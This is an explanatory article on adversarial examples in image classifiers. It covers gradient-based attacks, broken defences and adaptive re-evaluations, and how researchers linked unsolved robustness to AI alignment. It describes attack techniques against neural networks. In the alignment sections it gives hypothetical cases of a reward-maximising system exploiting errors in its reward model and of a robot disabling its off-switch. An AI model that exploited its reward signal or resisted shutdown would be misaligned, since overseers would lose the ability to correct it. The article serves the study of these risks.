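# Unsolved adversarial robustness as evidence about how hard AI alignment is

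## What is an adversarial example, and what would it mean to be robust?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would judge the input easily. In the usual case, an attacker changes the colour of each pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to see, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known about the effect in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many remedies, but none has fully solved the problem, even for thumbnail-sized pictures and tiny changes.

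Since 2017, researchers have also debated what this failure suggests about how hard AI alignment will be. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It differs from capability, since a system can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Some researchers took the persistent errors of image classifiers as a warning about alignment and others thought the comparison was poor, but both groups argue from the same image experiments and use the vocabulary that developed around them.

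### The discovery in 2013

Attacks on learned systems are older than today's deep networks, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces the research back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) added the finding that the best image-recognition networks of the time failed under changes that nobody could see.

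Training a neural network means computing the gradient of the loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is) with respect to every weight, then nudging the weights so that the loss falls. Szegedy and colleagues instead held the weights fixed and computed the gradient with respect to the pixels. They used this gradient to search for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network give a label they had chosen, while keeping every pixel within the range a real image can have. In one set of unrelated photographs, they got the network to label every altered picture "ostrich", even though the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

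Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the images deliberately altered to fool one network were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault could not be an accident of a single training run.

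Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples exist because the inputs a network gets wrong form tiny pockets, so rare that a test set almost never includes an input from one, but so densely scattered that almost every image is close to one.

### Many small changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that when a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

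A linear classifier shows the arithmetic. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products to get a score; above zero it answers "cat", below zero "dog". Suppose an attacker may move each input by at most a small amount ε (epsilon). To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the total shift is

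$$\Delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the picture, while the shift grows with the number of pixels.

The table uses ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01. This ε lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two standard collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 images are very small, while ImageNet images are closer in size to normal photographs. The last column gives the typical shift if a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, assuming all weights are the same size.

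| Image | Input numbers | Shift an attacker can force | Typical shift from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, 3 colours) | 3,072 | about 0.96 | about 0.017 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels, 3 colours) | 150,528 | about 47 | about 0.12 |

If the classifier turns its score into a probability in the usual logistic way, a shift of 0.96 is enough to flip a close call, say from 38% "cat" to 61%. A shift of 47 turns near-certainty for one answer into near-certainty for the other. The figure of 47 assumes that the weights in the bigger classifier are as large as those in the smaller one, and in practice they may well be smaller. An attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. If the weights within each classifier are equal in size, the attacker's advantage over random changes is the square root of the number of inputs,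 about 55 for the small picture and 388 for the large one, however large the weights are.

The same idea gives an attack on real networks that needs little computation, called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white. That is a large change, though a person can still read the digits easily. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. They also found that wrong answers fill broad, continuous regions once one moves in the right direction, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets.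 If different networks all end up resembling the same linear classifier, that would explain why one attack works on several of them.

The linear account has not held up as a literal description of deep networks. It assumes that a network is close to linear between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. The path to the adversarial image crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The sum over many inputs is still a good way to see why a large picture gives an attacker so much room, and the attack works whatever the right explanation is.

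### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so researchers measure robustness against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In the usual form, given by Carlini and colleagues, an altered version *x′* of a natural image *x* is adversarial if the distance between the two is at most ε and the model misclassifies *x′*. This definition assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

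The distance is normally an Lp norm, one of a family of mathematical measures of the size of a change, and an Lp perturbation is a change whose size stays within the fixed limit. L-infinity measures only the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, so it combines the changes to all the pixels. Real attackers don't have to stay within these limits, as critics have often pointed out, but the limits make it possible to define and compare robustness.

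Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming this much knowledge with an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less.

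A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the limit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when an attack fails, a harmful input may still exist that the search missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output. Many defences have looked strong only until someone attacked them properly. To make results comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking in *RobustBench* that runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, against every model.

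### Training against the attacker

A purely linear classifier cannot counter the effect of the sum above. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but nothing in ordinary training favours such a function. Adversarial training is meant to favour one by attacking the network during training, training it on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeating the attack as the network changes.

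Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula. For a collection of *N* training images it comes to this:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *w* is the network's weights, *f* is the network with those weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, which may move no pixel value by more than ε. The goal is to choose the weights that minimize the average loss over images when, for each image, an attacker has picked the allowed change that maximizes the loss. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and already knows the weights.

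In practice, the training program takes a small batch of images and searches for a damaging change to each one. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the changed images, and repeats the process with the next batch. The search is usually projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, after each step, brings the change back within the allowed size. Nobody can find the most damaging allowed change exactly for a network of useful size, so the result of training depends on how good the approximation is.

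How well a network resists attacks depends heavily on the attack used to train it. By training on the one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But they measured the 17.9% against the same one-step attack they had used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack with a large ε, the networks resisted that attack but had no resistance to the many-step version. Training on the many-step attack worked far better. In the tutorial's MNIST demonstration, which used a smaller ε of 0.1, it cut the error under attack from 71% to 2.8%.

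Robustness was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10 than on digits. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under their strongest white-box attack, the adversarially trained network was right 45.8% of the time. They called this result significant but still far from satisfactory, and hoped larger networks would do better.

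Years of work have made image classifiers more robust, but only up to a point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images, nearly six points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. Its accuracy under attack is 75.28%, so it still fails on about a quarter of the images, even though they are only 32 pixels wide.

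The right target may be somewhat below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people, with the language model GPT-4 as an extra judge, labelled the 2,629 test images that a leading robust model got wrong under attack. People also did worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and the study excluded 727 of the attacked images as invalid. It estimated average human accuracy at about 90%. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges, but it suggests that the test accounts for part of the gap between the models' accuracy and 100%, while the models' own errors still account for a large part.

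### Average case and worst case

All of these numbers depend on the distinction between a system's average and worst-case performance. Suppose a system fails once in every million actions. It would pass almost any test, since a trial of a thousand actions has only about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure. But over a billion actions, it would fail about a thousand times.

The rarer a failure is, the harder it is to catch by sampling. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker instead follows a gradient straight towards failures, however rare they are in ordinary use. This is why Carlini and colleagues value attacks even for systems that face no real adversary. If a powerful attacker tries hard to make a system fail and can't, that is strong evidence that the system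 won't fail by chance either.

An average failure rate also holds only for inputs like those in the test. A rate of one failure per million ordinary inputs doesn't limit how often a model fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. The digit classifiers of 2013 did well on the usual test but got every input wrong under attack.

A worst-case guarantee covers a model's behaviour on every possible input. Even perfect robust accuracy would fall well short of this, because robust accuracy takes the worst case only within a small distance of each test image and then averages over the images. It doesn't measure what the model does with images far from all of them.

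The same two standards apply to reward models, which matter a good deal in alignment. A reward model is a network that learns to predict human judgements, such as which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train another system to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. One standard is how well the score matches human judgement on typical outputs, and the other is how large the gap between them can be on any possible output.

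## Why did ten years of defences fail?

Most defences that researchers proposed after 2013 left adversarial examples in place and only made them harder to find with the attack the designers used as a test. When somebody else wrote a better attack, accuracy fell below the reported figure, often to zero. So many published defences failed this way between 2017 and 2020 that people worried about alignment could cite the failures as a track record. Adversarial training is the main exception.

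### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, attempts to classify altered images correctly had gone badly enough that several groups built detectors to reject them instead, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them.

One of the ten was by Grosse and colleagues. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, attacked it to get an altered copy of every training image, then trained a new classifier with an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial", for the altered copies. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence and tested it on new images altered to fool the original classifier. It flagged 98.5% of them and gave the right digit for half of the rest. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the new classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only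 about 10% larger than before (an average L2 distance of 2.26, up from 2.05).

The 98.5% result was real, but it showed only that the new classifier could recognise images made to fool the old one, which a sensible attacker has no reason to send. Where the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with eleven scores, in which the "adversarial" score was highest whenever the detector flagged an image. An ordinary attack on the merged function also succeeded every time.

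Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about the detector, and three added a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets. Combining several weak defences didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports new attacks that beat the combinations with small changes to the image.

An adaptive attack is written for one particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. In a fair test, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker starts work only after the designers have finished the defence, and gets another turn if they patch it. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker has the easier task, because one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

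### How a weak defence gets a high score

The usual test attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If that gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails, and the test counts each failure as an image the network classified correctly. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues looked for hidden gradients in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical proof that it could. Seven depended on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. The remaining two used adversarial training.

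The seven defences hid their gradients in several ways. Some added a step with no useful gradient to the network. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed on one run was a poor guide to the next. In others, the computation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large during backpropagation.

Thermometer encoding is a good case to follow from start to finish. Its designers, Goodfellow among them, began from his earlier idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and they set out to break the linearity. In place of each colour value *x*, a number between 0 and 1, they gave the network a row of *l* switches, where switch *k* is on if the colour is above *k/l*:

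$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten switches, a colour of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually flips no switches, but occasionally flips one. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

The designers knew this and wrote a special attack for the encoded images. On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, an ordinary network classifies almost no images correctly under attack. A network with thermometer encoding classified 50% correctly under the designers' attack. Adding adversarial training raised this to 80%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's network.

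The designers' own results contained a warning sign. The 80% network's accuracy dropped to 67% on images altered to fool a different network. An attacker who had never seen the network's weights therefore did more damage than one who had. Anyone with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the full-access attack must have been a poor one.

Athalye and colleagues got round the switches with a small trick. They ran the image through the real switches in the forward direction, but when computing the gradient they replaced each switch with a ramp:

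$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many small steps it still leads to an adversarial example. With thermometer encoding alone, the network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than the 47% for adversarial training alone in the same comparison. The designers had trained the combined version on images from their own weak attack, so it had learned to resist a weak attack.

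An equally simple method defeated defences that alter the image at random. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations before taking each step of the attack. One team, whose defence resized and padded images at random, had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". The averaged attack reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero.

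### Thirteen more in 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence paper tried an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from the main conferences again, all thirteen turned out to be weaker than their designers had reported.

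The table lists selected defences and their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is 8/255 in every row except the one for diverse networks, where it is about a third of that.

| Defence | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest signals in each layer (k-Winners-Take-All) | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A group of deliberately diverse networks | 48.4% | 0% |
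| A group of networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Blend the image with other images, on top of a robust network | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to hide the gradient. The network keeps only the largest signals in each layer, and even a tiny change to the image alters which ones it keeps, so the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by following the average slope over 20,000 random points near the image.

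The group of diverse networks hid nothing from attackers, and its designers had tested it with many attacks. But three of these were close variants of the same gradient search, and the designers had stopped all three after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without needing a new idea. Tripling the size of each search step cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. For the last few images, they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. After a few repeats, accuracy fell to 0%.

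Arithmetic alone could have shown that something was wrong with the results reported for the error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these identical pictures the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. The designers took their graph as evidence that they were not hiding gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues saw it as a telltale sign that they were, and found an unstable chain of logarithms that was spoiling the gradient.

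The detectors in the last row are the hardest to fault. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold. The designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool many detectors at once when it needed to fool only one, which wasted most of the permitted change to the input. An attack with a better goal lowered the defence's score by 18 points, and further effort lowered it very little more.

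Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also weren't trying to reduce every defence's accuracy to zero, and several in the table stayed well above it. Still, these defences came from peer-reviewed papers, and they failed even though most of the designers had tried to attack their own work and a published checklist was available. All but one of the design teams accepted that the new attacks succeeded, and the other didn't reply.

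### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds no component that could break the gradient, so the attacker's search runs as smoothly as on any other network but fails more often. Mądry and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 56.1% of the time against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Its accuracy fell gradually as the attack grew stronger, whereas a defence that hides its gradients tends to fail abruptly when someone finds the right attack.

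Athalye and colleagues also attacked the defence by Mądry and colleagues and could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level. They noted that the original paper already included all the checks that expose hidden gradients.

In the results above, though, thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net each added a gradient-hiding component to adversarial training and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. The component hindered the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing, so the network never trained on the inputs it most needed to learn from.

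One drawback of adversarial training is the amount of computation it requires. Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch of images. If the program first searches for damaging changes in seven steps, it computes seven more, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. ImageNet's images are much larger, and Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that others had found the method difficult to apply there at all. Faster versions exist, but they can produce less robust networks. A 2020 network trained with one of them scores 43.21% on the RobustBench ranking, and *Auto-ART* (2026) treats it as a baseline.

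Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Part of the six-point gap between the best robust CIFAR-10 network and the best ordinary one comes from their different designs, so Bunzel also compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design where published figures allowed it. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14 on CIFAR-100, which sorts similarly small pictures into a hundred classes. A company that chose a robust classifier would have to accept this loss even if nobody tampered with its images.

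### The scoreboard

Since 2020 the field has had a common measure, the RobustBench ranking, which tests defences with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the four as two versions of gradient search with different loss functions; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model; and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradient.

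Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by a few points a year. A 2023 network by Wang and colleagues reached 70.69%, and a 2024 network by Amini and colleagues ranks first in Bunzel's survey with 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* instead ranks first a different network of the same design, by Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel's survey appeared in July 2026 but contains no network newer than 2024.

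So progress on this ranking has stopped, at least for now. The ranking doesn't show whether researchers ran into a limit or moved on to other problems. Work on scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the amount of computing and data, is more direct evidence on that question. The scores still show that the partial gains are real, since ordinary networks get almost nothing right under these conditions.

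Those gains shrink quickly when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with adversarial training correctly classified 46.95% of CIFAR-10 images when the changes were limited to 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

### The same cycle in 2024

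In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. These scores were near the top of the ranking, and the method reached them without any adversarial training. Adding light adversarial training raised them to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best existing results by 5 and 9 points.

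The idea came partly from the human eye, which never sees an object as a single still image. The network receives the same image at four resolutions at once, each copy with a little random noise, shift and change of colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also noticed that when an attack makes a network call a dog a car, the middle layers still mostly represent a dog. So they took class scores from many layers and combined them with a rule they called CrossMax. For each class, it ignores the highest scores and takes, for example, the third highest, so an attacker gains little by making one layer's score very high.

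The evidence for this defence was better than for most. In addition to the AutoAttack score, there was the fact that changes made to fool the network often looked to people like the class the attacker was aiming for, as they tend to with truly robust networks. But a similar hint had been misleading before, with ME-Net.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They altered the network's final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak. They then built a stronger attack in stages, using the published code and 100 test images from each dataset.

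| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain gradient search, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average the gradient over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax during the search, then trying the resulting images on the real network, did more damage on both datasets than any other step added to the plain search, because CrossMax had been hiding the gradient. All of the techniques were years old by then. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, and this network scored about 62% on the standard automated test although its robustness was at most 11%.

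The attackers also made a mistake. The first version of the evaluation, written by four of its eventual seven authors, reported accuracy close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran for up to twenty rounds, and each round measured the limit on changes from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The changes could add up to 160/255, which anyone can see. The attackers acknowledged the bug, and the table shows the corrected results.

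Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. He reports a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, though this is still less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger or adversarially trained models behind the highest claims, because those were never released. Fort also showed a lecture audience two images from successful attacks, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the network. If that were common, some attacks counted as successful would have changed what the picture shows, even to people. But two images and a short list of options are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their altered images looked like the new class.

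Zhang and colleagues remark that defences without a proof of robustness have all been broken, except those based on adversarial training. Certified defences, which do have such a proof, have their own limits. Nicholas Carlini, who took part in all four of these re-evaluations, later drew a lesson from them for alignment researchers.

### An attacker who knows everything

All of these defences failed a demanding test. The attacker has the network's weights, knows how the defence works, can search for as long as necessary, and wins by finding a single misclassified point near an image. Athalye and colleagues defend most of these conditions. They think any convincing test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and send inputs to the network. They also see no reason to limit the attacker's computation, since a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no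 more robust than one that takes one second.

Real attackers often lack full access to the model, which makes their task somewhat harder. An attacker without the weights can train a similar network, attack that, and hope the altered images also fool the original. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time. But Carlini and Wagner also got past the detectors of 2017 this way, using a copy trained on different data. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) still described it as an open question whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access would hold up against a weaker one who adapts to them.

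How relevant these failures are to alignment depends a good deal on whether anything in an AI system's training or use searches for its errors as persistently as these attackers did, and with as much knowledge of how the system works.

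## How was the step from image classifiers to alignment first made?

Goodfellow (2017) presented *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* at a workshop on aligned AI during NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He argued that an AI system trained to please people may search for errors in its measure of human approval as persistently as an attacker searches for errors in an image classifier. He concluded that researchers probably have to solve adversarial robustness before alignment can guarantee safety.

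Part of the argument was at least a year old. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a system that makes screwdrivers. Its developers train a classifier on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then have the system build whatever the classifier most confidently labels "screwdriver". They want an average screwdriver, but the system might build an extremely tiny one, which is cheaper and easier to make.

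Taylor and her co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment. They blamed the training data, which contains few of the strange objects that a search for the highest score is likely to turn up. They cited the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy as evidence that classifiers fail in this way. Adding strange objects to the training data had not solved the problem, they wrote, because people may find such objects hard to label and networks trained on many adversarial examples are still fooled by others.

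### Goodfellow's argument

Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain, took alignment to mean learning and respecting human preferences. He said people had been working on alignment in that sense for decades. An object-recognition network learns how people prefer to sort images, and a program that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable learns how people prefer to sort sentences.

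Under this definition, every misclassified photograph is a small failure of alignment. But people agree about what most photographs show and can check a label at a glance, while they often disagree about what a powerful system should do and may be unable to tell whether it has done it. The definition obscures this difference.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers train a reward model instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the same conference, describes training a system from people's choices between pairs of short clips of its behaviour. OpenAI had used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Goodfellow agreed that human input helps such systems learn but asked whether it makes them robust.

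When a system is trained on a reward model, training pushes it towards anything that raises the model's score. Goodfellow compared this with an attack on a classifier. Someone who alters a picture until the network confidently labels it "airplane" is maximising the network's estimate of how much people would prefer to call it an airplane. Similarly, the trained system maximises the reward model's estimate of how much people would like what it does. The Future of Life Institute's report notes that an advanced system could inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its own reward function.

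Goodfellow considered two ways of avoiding the problem. One was for a system to produce things similar to what people have liked before, instead of searching for the highest score. The leading tools for this were generative adversarial networks, which he had helped to invent. One network makes imitations while another learns to tell them from real examples. Goodfellow showed pictures of a spaniel, a palace and a pizza made this way. He thought they were better than what a search for the highest score produces, but he did not find the approach a satisfying safety mechanism. Another network had learned to include floating symbols in its pictures of cats, presumably because many of its training pictures had captions.

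Several proposals for alignment recommended that a system ask a person whenever it is unsure. But networks are often much more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary images they classify correctly. A system with the same fault would fail to ask for help when it most needed it.

The system that the reward model trains also has weaknesses. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) reports that small changes to the input can make trained reinforcement-learning systems perform much worse. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes one case, in which a system playing the video game Pong moved its paddle down when it should have moved it up.

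### Goodfellow's caveats

Goodfellow used the word "if" in his claim deliberately, because he did not want to imply that alignment was the only or best way to make AI safe. He noted that people have different values, that some people have bad ones, and that people can cooperate without fully sharing them. He also thought alignment was less likely to succeed than methods based on a simple principle, such as having little impact on the world or taking only reversible actions, because alignment requires a model of human preferences, which nobody can inspect directly.

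He also said that adversarial examples within the usual L-infinity limit were not the real problem. For alignment, he wanted researchers to study the inputs that a reward-maximising system will reach.

This second caveat is hard to reconcile with his statement that reward maximisation puts learned components in "exactly the same situation" as an attack. An image attacker can set each pixel precisely but has to stay close to a real photograph. A reward-maximising system can move far from anything in the training data, but only through its actions, and it often learns only from the reward model's scores, without its gradients. Its search is therefore broader but less precise. The record of broken defences shows what a precise search near a photograph can find, which may be more or less than a reward-maximising system would find.

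Goodfellow ended with two recent defences he had helped develop, and warned that much work remained. One was ensemble adversarial training, which the top ten entries in one round of a public competition all used at least in part. The other was thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues broke within months.

### Christiano's worst case

In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that a catastrophic failure by a powerful system may quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on familiar inputs is therefore not enough. Developers also need to rule out even a very small probability that the system will fail too badly, including on new kinds of input. Christiano considered the difficulty of doing this one of the likeliest reasons that alignment might prove impossible for systems built with roughly current methods, though only if the empirical facts also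 turned out to be unfavorable.

He narrowed the task by separating benign failures, in which the system merely makes a mistake, from malign ones, in which it uses its competence towards a harmful end. A household robot fails benignly if it walks into a glass door, and malignly if it disables its off-switch so that nobody can interrupt its work. The misclassified images of the previous decade were benign failures, because the classifier gave a wrong label and did not act on it.

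Christiano hoped to rule out malign failures without preventing every mistake. He assumed that developers could arrange for the overseer, the person or system checking the work, to be considerably smarter than the system in training. Such an overseer could realistically recognise a malign output when shown one. He thought earlier researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined a system much smarter than its overseer.

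Christiano also argued that a malign failure takes intelligence, and that gradient descent makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. A harmful plan would have to use those same parts under different conditions, so developers might find signs of it by examining the network on ordinary training data. He described three families of techniques for addressing this problem and found all of them very difficult but none clearly hopeless. He wrote that if the problem had no solution, that would seriously call into question whether aligned machine learning is feasible.

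Christiano admitted that the line between malign and benign failures is not always sharp, and he gave an example close to Goodfellow's. In it, a system predicts what people want, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction would be harmless if nothing acted on it, but the search turns it into a malign failure because the system now applies its full intelligence to a goal that people don't share. Christiano hoped to avoid this by training systems to accept correction instead of pursuing the best predicted outcome, but he called that hope highly speculative.

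### Four arguments from the same failures

These early statements contain at least four different arguments. They rest on different premises, so evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | A powerful system is safe only if it never fails catastrophically on any input. Nobody can give an assurance of this kind for a learned system, even for small pictures. | Nobody can show that a powerful learned system is safe. |
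| The optimiser as attacker | Developers train or steer the system with a learned score. The score is far too high for some bad outcomes. The system searches well enough to find them. | The system will bring about bad outcomes that score well. |
| The wrong concepts | A network that had learned the concept people meant would not make these errors. Networks learn human values in the same way as they learn to recognise objects. | A network trained on human values will learn something else. |
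| The easy case first | Robust image classification is an easier problem of the same kind as alignment. Capable researchers have worked hard on it and failed. | Researchers will probably fail at alignment too, at least with similar methods. |

Taylor and colleagues had already asked for guarantees before Goodfellow's talk. They wanted to be sure that, after a certain period, a system would make no significant mistakes. A method that is right 95% of the time was not good enough for them, because in some settings a single small mistake could be catastrophic.

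They pointed to one approach that can meet this standard, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible given its data. It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under the right conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of times. But efficient versions existed only for sets of hypotheses far simpler than a neural network, and the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

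Goodfellow (2018) observes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that machine-learning researchers have traditionally assumed that examples are independent and come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails once an attacker chooses the inputs.

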